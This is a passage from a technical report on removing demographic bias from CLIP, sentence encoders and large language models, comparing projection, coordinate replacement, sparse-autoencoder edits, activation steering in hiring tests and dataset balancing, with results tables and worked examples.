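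Its results vary widely. Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied it to ViT-B/16 in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*. Gender skew fell from 0.218 to 0.161 on FairFace but rose from 0.114 to 0.179 on UTKFace, and age skew rose on both. The gender version also lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 65.1%. An, Jang and colleagues (2026) report a larger increase in skew for stereotyped queries, from 0.338 to 0.520, in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*.

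Proxies could explain why removing a gender direction makes results more skewed. In the invented example, the gender direction put men ahead of women by 0.06. If it did the same for a different query but proxies put women ahead by 0.10, women would lead by 0.04 overall. Removing the gender direction would then widen their lead to 0.10.

Lian and colleagues object that the projection also removes wanted content. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, the first for gender and the second for being a doctor, so that "male doctor" is (0.6, 0.8) and "female doctor" is (−0.6, 0.8). Projecting out both prompts deletes both coordinates, including the one for doctors. Projecting out only their difference, (1.2, 0), deletes just the gender coordinate. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, so projecting out both prompts does less damage, but it still removes some of the query's subject because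 the prompts share it.

### A formula for the compromise

In March 2026 Lian and colleagues published a method that uses only the differences. For each group, GPT-5 rewrites the query in several ways, such as "a photo of a man doctor" and "a photo of a masculine doctor". The average of their embeddings, rescaled to length 1, represents the group. The differences between groups span the bias subspace, and the method splits any embedding e, of a text or an image, into a part e∥ inside this subspace and a part e⊥ perpendicular to it. It then looks for a new embedding u of length 1 that solves:

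$$\min_u\; w_1\|u_\parallel\|+w_2\,(1-u\cdot e)$$

The first term measures how much of the attribute remains, and the second how far u has turned away from the original. Full projection is best for the first term and leaving e unchanged is best for the second. Lian and colleagues avoid choosing the weights w₁ and w₂. They rescale each loss to run from 0 to 1 and take the point where the two are equal, which makes the larger of the two as small as possible. With a and b as the lengths of e∥ and e⊥, the solution is:

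$$u=\alpha\,\frac{e_\parallel}{a}+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\frac{e_\perp}{b},\qquad \alpha=\frac{E-b\sqrt{E^2-a^2}}{E^2+b^2},\qquad E=a+\frac{1-b}{a}$$

For "male doctor" at (0.6, 0.8), α is 0.24 and the new embedding is (0.24, 0.97). Its cosine with the original is 0.92, compared with 0.80 after full projection, but 40% of the gender component remains. This share ranges from 38% for embeddings with a very small gender component to 50% for those that are almost entirely gender. The method therefore weakens the association, but a probe can still detect the attribute.

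The promised limit on lost utility concerns the match between an image and a text. With the subscripts I and T for image and text, the limit is:

$$|u_I\cdot u_T-e_I\cdot e_T|\;\le\;\sqrt{2(1-u_I\cdot e_I)}+\sqrt{2(1-u_T\cdot e_T)}$$

Each square root is the distance one embedding has moved, and a vector's cosine with another vector of length 1 can't change by more than the distance the vector moves. The limit is loose. If both embeddings had the proportions of (0.6, 0.8), their cosine could change by up to 0.80. Even with gender components of 0.1, it could change by 0.12, which is enough to reorder search results with close scores. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers the embeddings' geometry, not accuracy on a task.

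In practice, the losses were much smaller than the limit allows. On Flickr30K captions in which "person" replaced words such as "man" and "woman", the method lowered the gender skew of the larger ViT-L/14 version of CLIP from 0.203 to 0.118. The right picture appeared in the top five for 90.4% of captions, compared with 91.0% before. Chuang and colleagues' two variants reached skews of 0.141 and 0.143, with retrieval of 84.4% and 85.3%.

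Debiasing helped only modestly when CLIP had to recognise occupations in FACET, a set of photographs of people labelled with 52 occupations, of which Lian and colleagues used 18. The average gap in true-positive rate between men and women fell from 8.9 to 8.3 percentage points. The largest gap for any occupation fell from 49.8 to 47.5 points, which would still make the system unusable for that occupation. CLIP's overall F1 score hardly changed.

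Lian and colleagues also edited the text embeddings that guide the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. Based on their scores, 84% of the pictures for an average occupation showed the more common gender before the edit, and 78% did after it. Projection did equally well on this measure. But on five difficult prompts that specified a gender, the generator drew the right gender 75.4% of the time before any edit, 74.6% with the new method and 53.4% with projection.

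### Replacing coordinates or removing a subspace

SFID, which Jung, Jang and Wang published in 2024, edits individual coordinates. It trains a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict the attribute from the embedding, and selects the coordinates that contribute most to the forest's predictions. It then finds the examples that the forest classifies with the least confidence and, in every embedding, replaces each selected coordinate with its average value among those examples.

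This makes sense if a small set of coordinates holds the attribute. Zhao and colleagues tested that assumption on ViT-B/32, whose embeddings have 512 coordinates. Among the 100 coordinates most useful for predicting gender in FairFace, 37 were also in the top 100 for race and 31 in the top 100 for age. Race and age shared 20, about what two random selections of 100 would share (19.5). Even a chance overlap causes side effects, because replacing a coordinate removes all the information it holds. The important coordinates also differed between datasets, and only 40 of the top 100 for gender in FairFace were in the top 100 in FACET.

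Zhao and colleagues' alternative, Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD), removes directions instead of coordinates. It finds them with INLP, the method that repeatedly trains a linear classifier and projects out the direction it uses. SPD stops after a chosen number of steps, r, and then adds back an average:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x-U^\top Ux+U^\top U\,\bar{x}_{\text{low}}$$

The rows of U are the removed directions, and x̄_low is the average embedding of the examples a random forest was least certain about. The added term is the same for everyone, so it can't reveal anyone's group. It keeps the embeddings near their usual position, which raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 CLIP on FACET from 50.2% to 51.4% and barely changed the disparity between groups.

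The table shows how often a newly trained linear probe predicted each attribute correctly from the edited FairFace embeddings.

| Edit | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| SFID on gender, 100 coordinates | 94.0% | 71.3% | 59.9% |
| SPD on gender, r = 5 | 67.7% | 71.5% | 60.1% |
| SPD on gender, r = 10 | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| SPD on race, r = 5 | 94.7% | 27.5% | 59.9% |
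| SPD on race, r = 10 | 68.3% | 19.1% | 47.5% |
| SPD on age, r = 5 | 94.0% | 69.6% | 30.0% |
| SPD on age, r = 10 | 55.5% | 30.8% | 29.6% |

SFID replaced almost a fifth of the coordinates but barely affected the gender probe, because the other 412 contain much of the same information. SPD removed far more, but removing race at r = 10 also cut gender accuracy from 94.7% to 68.3%, and removing age at r = 10 lowered gender accuracy more than removing gender did. This loss would harm a search for "a woman in her eighties" even if the developer wanted to remove only race.

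Much of this loss looks avoidable. The largest of FairFace's nine age groups contains about 30% of the people, so a probe that always guessed that group would do as well as the one trained after SPD at r = 5. Raising r to 10 removed almost no more information about age but destroyed most of the information about gender and race. Zhao and colleagues describe r as the number of removed directions, but their equations remove up to one direction per category at every step. If r counts steps, r = 10 removes up to 90 directions for nine age groups but no more than 20 for gender, which would help explain why removing age and race did more damage. LEACE would need to remove at most eight directions for nine age groups.

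Zhao and colleagues used r = 5 for practical tasks. In image search with ViT-B/32, gender skew fell from 0.172 to 0.070 with SPD and 0.074 with SFID. On FACET, the difference between how often CLIP assigned an occupation to one gender and to the other fell from 11.6 points to 9.9 with SPD and 10.2 with SFID. A probe could predict gender from SFID's embeddings 94% of the time and from SPD's 68%, yet the search results were about equally balanced, because a ranking depends on whether the query's embedding points towards one gender, not on whether a classifier could find gender in the photographs. In Stable Diffusion XL, SPD only slightly reduced the share of pictures showing the more common gender for each occupation, from 83% to 79%.

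### Switching off features

DebiasLens, which An and colleagues published in February 2026, looks for parts of an embedding that a person can recognise. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original from the list. Each number in the long list, called a feature here, ideally responds to one thing, such as a beard or an elderly face. The method has four steps:

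1. Train the autoencoder on face photographs or captions, without using group labels.
2. With labelled examples, find features that are active for at least 90% of one group and don't reach that level in any other group.
3. Set the strongest such feature for each group to zero and rebuild the embedding.
4. Mix 60% of the rebuilt embedding with 40% of the original.

Editing the text encoder of ViT-B/16 lowered the gender skew of FairFace searches from 0.335 to 0.162 for occupations and from 0.325 to 0.081 for stereotyped queries. Accuracy on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished kinds of object, fell from 99.1% to 98.5%. The mixing in the last step is needed to keep accuracy high. Using only the rebuilt embedding cut it to 87.8%, and to 59.1% when An and colleagues edited the image encoder instead.

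They also applied DebiasLens to InternVL2, a model that answers questions about pictures. For some questions, the model answered "yes" at significantly different rates for photographs of men and women. DebiasLens reduced the share of such questions by 40% to 50%, with some loss of general performance.

In the image version, nearly all the reduction in gender skew seems to come from passing the embedding through the autoencoder, not from switching off the gender features. When An and colleagues switched off randomly chosen features in the image encoder, gender skew was 0.141, almost the same as the 0.139 they got by switching off the gender features. Both are well below the unedited model's 0.219 for similar queries. The choice of features did matter for age and race. Age skew was 0.832 with the age features off and 0.958 with random ones off, and race skew was 0.558 with the race features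 off and 0.610 with random ones off.

DebiasLens also leaves gender easy to predict from image embeddings. A probe identified it 95.9% of the time from the original embeddings and 95.2% of the time from the edited ones.

### Which encoder contains more bias?

Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025), in *Freeze and Reveal*, retrained one encoder at a time on captioned photographs of celebrities that run against stereotypes about features such as smiles and glasses. They kept the rest of the model fixed. They then tested whether the model could tell the gender of people in photographs taken at work, and measured the gender gap as the difference in accuracy between men and women. They reasoned that the encoder whose retraining narrowed this gap more must have contained more of the bias.

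| Model and test | Unedited | Text encoder retrained | Image encoder retrained | Both retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one person | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CLIP, two people | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| PaliGemma 2, one person | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| PaliGemma 2, two people | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Kavuri and colleagues concluded that CLIP's image encoder is more biased than its text encoder, and that the opposite is true of PaliGemma 2, a Google model that generates text about pictures. In the one-person test of PaliGemma 2, the gaps for the two encoders are similar, but accuracy differs greatly. Retraining the text side raised accuracy from 0.63 to 0.99, while retraining the image side lowered it to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The gap after retraining the image side was only 0.03 because the model failed on men and women alike.

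Retraining also shows which part of a model is easiest to correct, but the gap may come from another part. PaliGemma 2's text side has 2.5 billion parameters and its image side has 0.5 billion, and Kavuri and colleagues suggest that this difference in size affected the result. Retraining on thousands of captions with "he" and "she" may also simply have made the model better at the test.

Other experiments on CLIP gave mixed results about which encoder to edit. DebiasLens reduced occupation skew more through the text encoder of ViT-B/16 but more through the image encoder of ViT-L/14. In each case, editing both encoders gave a result between the two. Lian and colleagues' method left a skew of about 0.13 when applied to either encoder alone and a lower skew of 0.118 when applied to both. The best choice seems to depend on the version of the model, the method and the test, so a developer has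 to try editing each encoder alone and both together.

### People who belong to several groups

Balancing each attribute separately can leave combinations unbalanced. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of light-skinned women, dark-skinned women, light-skinned men and dark-skinned men, and the top ten results show five light-skinned women and five dark-skinned men. Gender and skin tone are both balanced, so each has a skew of zero. But light-skinned women make up half of the results and only a quarter of the collection, which is a skew of ln 2, or 0.69, and dark-skinned women don't appear.

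Berg and colleagues expected their method to work for combinations of attributes but didn't test this. Lian and colleagues tested combinations using COCO photographs labeled for perceived gender and skin tone. Their closed-form method lowered the highest skew of any combination from 0.134 to 0.101. SFID hardly changed it (0.132), and projection slightly raised it (0.136). CLIP-clip, an older method that deletes the coordinates most informative about the attribute, lowered it slightly further, to 0.099. However, CLIP-clip also lowered the share of captions with the right picture in the top five from 83.8% to 76.1%, while the closed-form method lowered it to 81.1%.

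The same method also slightly reduced differences in how accurately CLIP recognised blond hair in celebrity photographs of younger and older men and women. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest true-positive rates, averaged over blond and non-blond hair, fell from 25.1 to 23.6 points.

An and colleagues also tested switching off features for several attributes at once. Switching off gender features alone lowered gender skew by 8.0%, age skew by 5.6% and racial skew by 1.3%. Switching off features for gender, age and race together lowered them by 11.4%, 19.5% and 12.0%, so the edits don't cancel each other out. But each figure measures skew in only one attribute, so the hypothetical search that returned no dark-skinned women would still get a perfect score.

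### Editing only the queries that need it

Every method so far applies the same kind of edit to a search for "teapot" as to a search for "CEO", even though the teapot search doesn't involve people. In July 2026 Han and colleagues proposed a test for whether each query is sensitive. It finds the picture that best matches the query, then measures how well the same picture matches prompts that name demographic groups. If the two scores are within 0.02 of each other, the method treats the query as sensitive.

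For a sensitive query, the method briefly retrains the text encoder to keep good matches while favouring pictures from groups that are rare among the top 1,024 results. For other queries, it improves only the match. It restores the original encoder before the next query.

Balancing only selected queries avoided a large loss of accuracy. When Han and colleagues applied the balancing step to every query, age skew on UTKFace fell to 0.149, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.3% to 54.0%. When they used a test to select the queries, skew was 0.151 and accuracy rose to 70.4%. Most of that increase came from using a larger version of CLIP to guide the retraining. In the gender experiment, accuracy was 68.7% when the guiding model was the same size as the one being retrained.

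Sensitive queries were easy to identify in these experiments because nearly all queries came from collections of people or from ImageNet's mostly non-human categories. The test sometimes failed when objects or scenery dominated a picture of a person. Search was also slower, with a sensitive query taking 467 milliseconds, about a hundred times as long as with ordinary CLIP.

### Gains and costs compared

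The table shows gender skew and utility before and after each edit. Only rows with the same benchmark are comparable.

| Benchmark and CLIP version | Method | Gender skew | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K, top 100, ViT-B/32 | Learned prompts | 0.172 → 0.150 | 83.1% → 82.7% |
| | DeAR | 0.172 → 0.139 | 83.1% → 83.3% |
| | SFID | 0.172 → 0.074 | 83.1% → 82.7% |
| | SPD | 0.172 → 0.070 | 83.1% → 83.5% |
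| Flickr30K, top 1,000, ViT-L/14 | Learned prompts | 0.203 → 0.129 | 91.0% → 87.2% |
| | Prompt projection | 0.203 → 0.141 | 91.0% → 84.4% |
| | SFID | 0.203 → 0.136 | 91.0% → 86.8% |
| | Closed-form method | 0.203 → 0.118 | 91.0% → 90.4% |
| FairFace, occupations, ViT-B/16 | DebiasLens, text encoder | 0.335 → 0.162 | 99.1% → 98.5% |
| UTKFace, ViT-B/16 | Prompt projection | 0.114 → 0.179 | 68.3% → 65.1% |
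| | Selective editing | 0.114 → 0.051 | 68.3% → 70.4% |

For the Flickr30K tests, utility is the share of captions for which the right picture ranks in the top five. For DebiasLens it is accuracy on ImageNette, and for the last two rows it is accuracy on ImageNet. When calculating skew on Flickr30K, Zhao and colleagues count both under-representation and over-representation of a group, while Lian and colleagues count only over-representation.

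These choices can change the ranking. SFID did far better than learned prompts in Zhao and colleagues' test but slightly worse in Lian and colleagues' test. In each comparison, the researchers' own method had the best balance of fairness and utility, which may reflect how carefully they tuned each method. Small differences also mean little. SPD beat SFID by 0.004 on Flickr30K, but each method's skew had a standard deviation of about 0.06 across ten runs.

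## Do these methods work inside large language models?

A developer can edit static word vectors once and publish the result. A large language model has no single table to edit, because each of its layers recalculates the vector for every token (a word or part of a word) from the surrounding text. In Gemma-3 12B, a Google model with 48 layers, a 500-token résumé produces 24,000 vectors, and the next résumé produces different ones. Developers therefore edit these vectors, called activations, while the model runs. In a 2025 hiring experiment, this nearly closed racial gaps of up to 12 percentage points. In other models and tasks, similar edits had little effect, made the model reject everyone, or increased the bias in its output.

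### From words to sentences

Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, adapted hard debiasing to embeddings of whole sentences. Their method, SentenceDebias, has four steps:

1. List words that differ only in the group they refer to, such as "he" and "she" or "church", "mosque" and "synagogue".
2. Find real sentences that contain one of these words, and swap in the others to make matching versions. The sentences came from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, television dialogue and spoken reviews.
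3. Embed all the sentences, subtract the average of each matching set, and find the k directions along which the results vary most.
4. Subtract the projection onto those directions from every new sentence embedding h:

$$\hat h=h-\sum_{j=1}^{k}(h\cdot v_j)\,v_j$$

Liang and colleagues skipped hard debiasing's equalising step because nobody can list all the pairs of sentences that would need it.

The paper's main formula seems to subtract the wrong average in step 3. Suppose the sentences about coding have embeddings (1, 3) for "boy" and (−1, 3) for "girl", and those about a playground have (1, −3) and (−1, −3). Subtracting each pair's average leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which gives the gender direction. The main formula instead subtracts the average of all the "boy" sentences from each "boy" sentence, and does the same for "girl". That leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3), so the method would delete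 the topic and keep gender. The paper's step-by-step algorithm appears to use each pair's average, as hard debiasing does.

In BERT, SentenceDebias reduced the association of male names with careers and female names with family from a d of 0.477 to −0.096. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, then tested SentenceDebias more widely, along with INLP and three other methods. They used a version of WEAT that puts the words into simple sentences, and averaged the absolute value of d over several tests. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

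| Model and edit | Gender bias | Race bias | Perplexity after gender edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.620 | 0.620 | 4.5 |
| BERT, SentenceDebias | 0.434 | 0.612 | 4.5 |
| BERT, INLP | 0.204 | 0.639 | 6.2 |
| GPT-2 | 0.113 | 0.448 | 30.2 |
| GPT-2, SentenceDebias | 0.251 | 0.421 | 65.5 |
| GPT-2, INLP | 0.119 | 0.447 | 42.5 |

Both methods reduced gender bias in BERT but hardly changed race bias in BERT or GPT-2. None of GPT-2's gender results was statistically significant before the edit, which Meade and colleagues took as a reason to doubt the test.

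On another benchmark, SentenceDebias looked much better. It lowered the share of gender questions on which GPT-2 preferred a stereotype from 62.7% to 56.1%. The ideal is 50%, but a model that chose at random would also score 50%, and the edit more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity, so some of the improvement may come from damage to the model. The most consistent method in the survey, Self-Debias, changes the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. It prompts the model to write something discriminatory, then lowers the probability of the words that this prompt makes likely.

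### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Unlike Meade and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested decisions about people. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they asked models whether to interview job applicants. They took 120 real résumés from IT workers, excluded nine very long ones, and changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short legal reminder to three paragraphs on equal opportunity.

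Karvonen and Marks found that, with a basic prompt, four open models selected Black and White applicants for interviews at nearly equal rates. When they added a job location and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page, the models favoured Black applicants by 2 to 12 percentage points, and women by smaller margins. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 7 to 9 points. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

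Other audits also find that recent models tend to favour these groups, but by smaller margins. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and suggested that this resulted from developers' efforts to correct bias after pre-training. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that OpenAI's 2023 model favoured White applicants by 2.12 points, its 2024 models favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and its 2026 models showed no gap. Systems that rank résumés by their embeddings may still have the older bias. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a 2024 audit of such systems found that they favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons. A correction that always raised Black applicants' scores would therefore reduce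 bias in some systems and increase it in others.

Karvonen and Marks's edit doesn't depend on which group the model favours. They ran the model on short invented scenarios that differed in the person's race or gender and averaged the activations for each group. They took the difference between the two averages, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rescaled the result to length 1 to get a direction u. The edit then sets every activation v to the midpoint b between the two groups along u:

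$$v_{\text{new}}=v-\sum_{d\,\in\,\{\text{race, gender}\}}(v\cdot u_d-b_d)\,u_d$$

If the groups average 10 and 12 along the race direction, the edit sets every activation's value in that direction to 11. Ordinary projection would set it to 0, far from any value the model normally produces. In early trials, projection worked on two of the models but severely damaged the two Gemma-3 models.

The edit applies to every token at every layer. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models selected Black applicants for interviews than White ones, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, before and after the edit.

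| Model | Basic prompt | With Meta's description | After editing | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 73.2% → 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 75.7% → 75.2% |

The edit also brought the average racial gap below one point when the prompt described General Motors and told the model to accept only the top 10% of applicants. This is strong evidence that the edit works on these models, because Karvonen and Marks computed the directions from quite different texts.

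Averaging across instructions hides some larger gaps, because opposite gaps can cancel out. After the edit, Mistral favoured White applicants by 3.2 points with one instruction and Black applicants by 1.8 points with another. In Gemma-3 12B, the edit widened the gap in favour of women from 3.6 to 5.4 points with one instruction. Each rate comes from only about 220 decisions, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

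Editing also changed how many applicants were selected for interviews. Mistral selected 46% of Black applicants and 34% of White applicants before editing, and 33% of each group afterwards. Gemma-3 12B's selection rates rose from 59% and 48% to 67% for both groups. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to readjust how selective the model is, then recheck the gap between groups.

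### When is steering the same as LEACE?

Changing activations to control a model's behaviour is called steering. Often this means adding a vector to every activation, which moves all groups equally and so leaves the difference between their means unchanged. To remove a concept, developers commonly take the difference s between the average activations with and without it, then project it out:

$$f(h)=h-(h\cdot s)\,s$$

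Gaintseva and colleagues proved that this is LEACE, the smallest edit that achieves linear guardedness, if the activations have a mean of zero, every coordinate has a variance of 1, and no two coordinates are correlated. The vector s must also have length 1, but their definition makes scaling it to that length optional. If s were (2, 0), the formula would turn (1, 1) into (−3, 1) instead of (0, 1).

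The result follows from the two-group formula for LEACE. With a mean of zero and an identity covariance matrix, the whitening has no effect and the formula becomes:

$$r(x)=x-\delta\,\frac{\delta\cdot x}{\delta\cdot\delta}$$

This is ordinary projection along δ, the difference between the group means.

Real activations don't meet these conditions. GPT-2's vectors, for example, lie in a narrow cone instead of spreading evenly around zero. Plain projection still equalises the group means, but it changes the activations more than LEACE would, especially if their mean is far from zero. That may be why projection damaged Gemma-3.

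Karvonen and Marks's midpoint avoids the large shift, but their published formula doesn't guarantee linear guardedness. Suppose the group means differ by (2, 2) and the coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 2. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation gives the direction (2, 1). Removing that direction leaves a difference of (−0.4, 0.8), which a linear probe could use to predict race. LEACE avoids the problem by measuring the attribute along one direction and subtracting along another. The small hiring gaps after Karvonen and Marks's edit therefore don't show that it erased race from the activations.

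### Other models and tasks

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) reports less success with two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. Nguyen and Tan gave the models invented university and job applications with names that suggested one of four racial groups. To find where a model represented race, they copied part of one applicant's activation into another's and looked for the part that affected the decision in the same way as changing the name. In Gemma, that part was a subspace of 500 dimensions out of 2,048.

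The bias score measures how much decisions varied by race for equally qualified applicants, on a scale from 0 to 50. Replacing the race part of Gemma's activations with its average over all groups lowered the score from 13.5 to 5.8 for admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 for hiring. Projecting out the race subspace lowered the admissions score further, to 2.6, but made Gemma reject every job applicant. Rejecting everyone gives a perfect score of 0, so the score means little without the acceptance rate. The edits didn't fix LLaMA's hiring bias. Anti-bias instructions also failed, and a simple request not to discriminate raised Gemma's hiring score to 20.3.

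The subspace also transferred poorly. When Nguyen and Tan presented the same kind of university application as a bulleted list, averaging cut Gemma's acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. In hiring, removing the subspace from admissions lowered the bias score from 7.3 to 2.7, but removing a random subspace lowered it to 4.0, so much of the improvement may have had nothing to do with race. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited two directions at every layer instead of hundreds at one layer, which might explain their better results. Even so, a developer who changes the format of a prompt should test the edit again.

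Medical decisions were harder to correct. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in Gemma-2 2B that responded to mentions of Black patients, but also to cocaine use and imprisonment. When the model invented patients who abused cocaine, 88% of them were Black. Switching off the feature reduced this to 46%, while an anti-bias instruction reduced it to 64%.

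Ahsan and Wallace then gave two Gemma-2 models real hospital notes and realistic pain cases that differed only in the patient's stated race. Switching off all the race features they had found changed the models' preference between "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9%. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the racial gap in four of five tests, though it overcorrected in the cocaine test. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that the models mix race with medical concepts in complex cases, so that removing one would also damage the other.

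An edit can reduce bias in a model's activations while increasing it in the output. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) projected out a gender direction in two Qwen models that recommended films and other items. Internal gender bias fell to between a third and an eighth of its original level, but output bias rose in every condition tested, in the worst case from 0.359 to 0.764. As with CLIP, the gender direction may have been offsetting a proxy that favoured the other group.

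Conversely, a model's decisions can be equal even when its activations differ. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 12B pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was associated with Black or White people. There was no racial gap in approvals, but the difference between the activations grew through most of the layers. Adding at least five times the average difference to the activations at sensitive layers could reverse nearly all decisions of a given type, but this is weak evidence that the difference at its natural size would affect a decision.

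### Colleges and postcodes

Deleting names from résumés often doesn't hide race, because other details suggest it. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), for instance, reports demographic bias from subtle sociocultural markers in anonymised résumés. Karvonen and Marks tested this by removing names and adding membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Mistral and Gemma-3 12B both favoured applicants from the Black colleges by 7.6 points. After the edit to the race direction, they favoured applicants from the White colleges by 1.0 and 2.2 points respectively. The race direction came from texts that didn't mention these colleges, so the models had probably inferred race from the college and used it in their decisions.

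Editing the race direction can't help if a model uses a proxy without inferring race. Suppose 80% of Black applicants and 20% of White applicants live in one postcode, and a model interviews 30% of people from there and 60% of people from elsewhere. It will interview 36% of Black applicants and 54% of White applicants, even if its activations contain no information about race beyond the postcode. A test that changes only the name on each application would find no gap, because the postcode would stay the same. Removing the postcode from the activations would close the gap, but it would also remove legitimate information, such as whether the applicant lives close enough to commute.

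Correcting the final score has the same problem. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) adjusted hiring scores to remove the measured effect of protected attributes. This brought the groups' selection rates closer together but did not make them equal, because the remaining qualifications were correlated with the protected attributes.

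## Does changing the training data work better than editing the embeddings?

Changing the training data sometimes works better. In one comparison, masking gender-related words in a classifier's training text narrowed its gender gap more than INLP or R-LACE did. In another, balancing a set of photographs by gender did less to reduce bias than training the encoder to hide gender. The methods here change the text or pictures and keep the training objective, the reverse of what GN-GloVe does.

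### How bias enters from the data

If a collection has 700 pictures of men and 300 of women, a model trained on it may treat a person as male by default. If half of the men but only a tenth of the women appear in offices, the model can also learn to associate offices with men. The captions can differ too, for example by calling the men "engineers" and the women "beautiful" when both sit at the same desks.

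Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, found all three problems in a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures. Developers have used it to train versions of CLIP. The researchers labelled the people in four steps:

1. A detector drew boxes around 277 million people. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which left 200 million people in 108 million pictures.
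2. Three models that can describe pictures labelled samples of the boxes for perceived gender and race. The researchers kept boxes on which all three agreed, with a few exceptions for boxes that contained both men and women.
3. Two classifiers learned from these examples and labelled everyone else.
4. Another model wrote a description of each person.

The classifiers matched the agreed labels 97.2% of the time for gender and 87.4% for race. These figures overstate the classifiers' accuracy, because the test pictures were also ones on which the models had agreed. When two people labelled 648 pictures by race, they agreed with the classifier (a kappa of 0.64) almost as much as with each other (0.65), so the labels are about as consistent as human guesses.

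Men made up 42% of the boxes and women 35%, with the rest unclear or mixed. White people made up about 28%, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. In over half of the boxes, race was unclear. Only 17% of the pictures showed both men and women. In most of the others, a model can associate every word of the caption with a single gender.

Girrbach and colleagues then searched the captions for 63 crime-related words. Relative to their share of the collection, men appeared with these words 57% more often, Black people 51% more often and Middle Eastern people 206% more often, while White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often. The person pictured might be a victim or a judge rather than the accused, but a model that learns from co-occurrence can't be relied on to make that distinction. Captions were also negative more often for men (33%) than for women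 (21%), and most often for Middle Eastern people (40%).

Girrbach and colleagues tested how much of this bias reaches the models, using 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "client". For each word, they calculated the share of women in pictures with that word in the caption, then measured how strongly CLIP associated the word with women. In a linear fit, the share of women explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias, depending on which photographs represented men and women. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, which learned from similar data, it explained 63% and 64%. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired these words with people who weren't White.

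These percentages don't show whether the models exaggerate the imbalances in the data, and neither does the correlation between word embeddings and employment statistics. Girrbach and colleagues also didn't retrain any model on corrected data, so their result doesn't show that correcting the data would remove 60% or 70% of the bias.

### Balanced labels and unbalanced pictures

The simplest remedy is to discard pictures until each label appears equally often with men and women. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tried this with the object labels in COCO and the activity labels in imSitu. They trained a network to predict the labels, then trained a second model, the attacker, to predict the gender of the people in a picture from the network's output.

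Some leakage is inevitable if the correct labels reveal gender. The researchers therefore trained another attacker on the correct labels, after adding enough random errors to match the network's accuracy. They called the difference in accuracy between the two attackers bias amplification.

| | COCO, all | COCO, balanced | imSitu, all | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
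| Gender guessed from correct labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Gender guessed from labels with errors | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Gender guessed from network's output | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Amplification, in points | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| F1 score on the task | 53.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 33.9 |

Balancing the training data almost eliminated the gender information in the labels, but amplification stayed about the same. It also removed nearly three-quarters of the COCO pictures and lowered F1 by 11 points.

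Wang and colleagues suggest that the network uses features that nobody labelled, such as children in pictures of cooking. Suppose a balanced set has 100 women and 100 men cooking, and the same numbers doing something else. Children appear with 60 of the women and 20 of the men who are cooking, and with 30 of the women and 10 of the men who are not. Two-thirds of the pictures with children therefore show cooking, so a network might learn to predict cooking whenever it detects a child. It would then predict cooking for 90 women and only 30 men, although the labels were balanced. Someone could label the children and balance them too, but aprons, kitchens and many other details would still be unlabelled.

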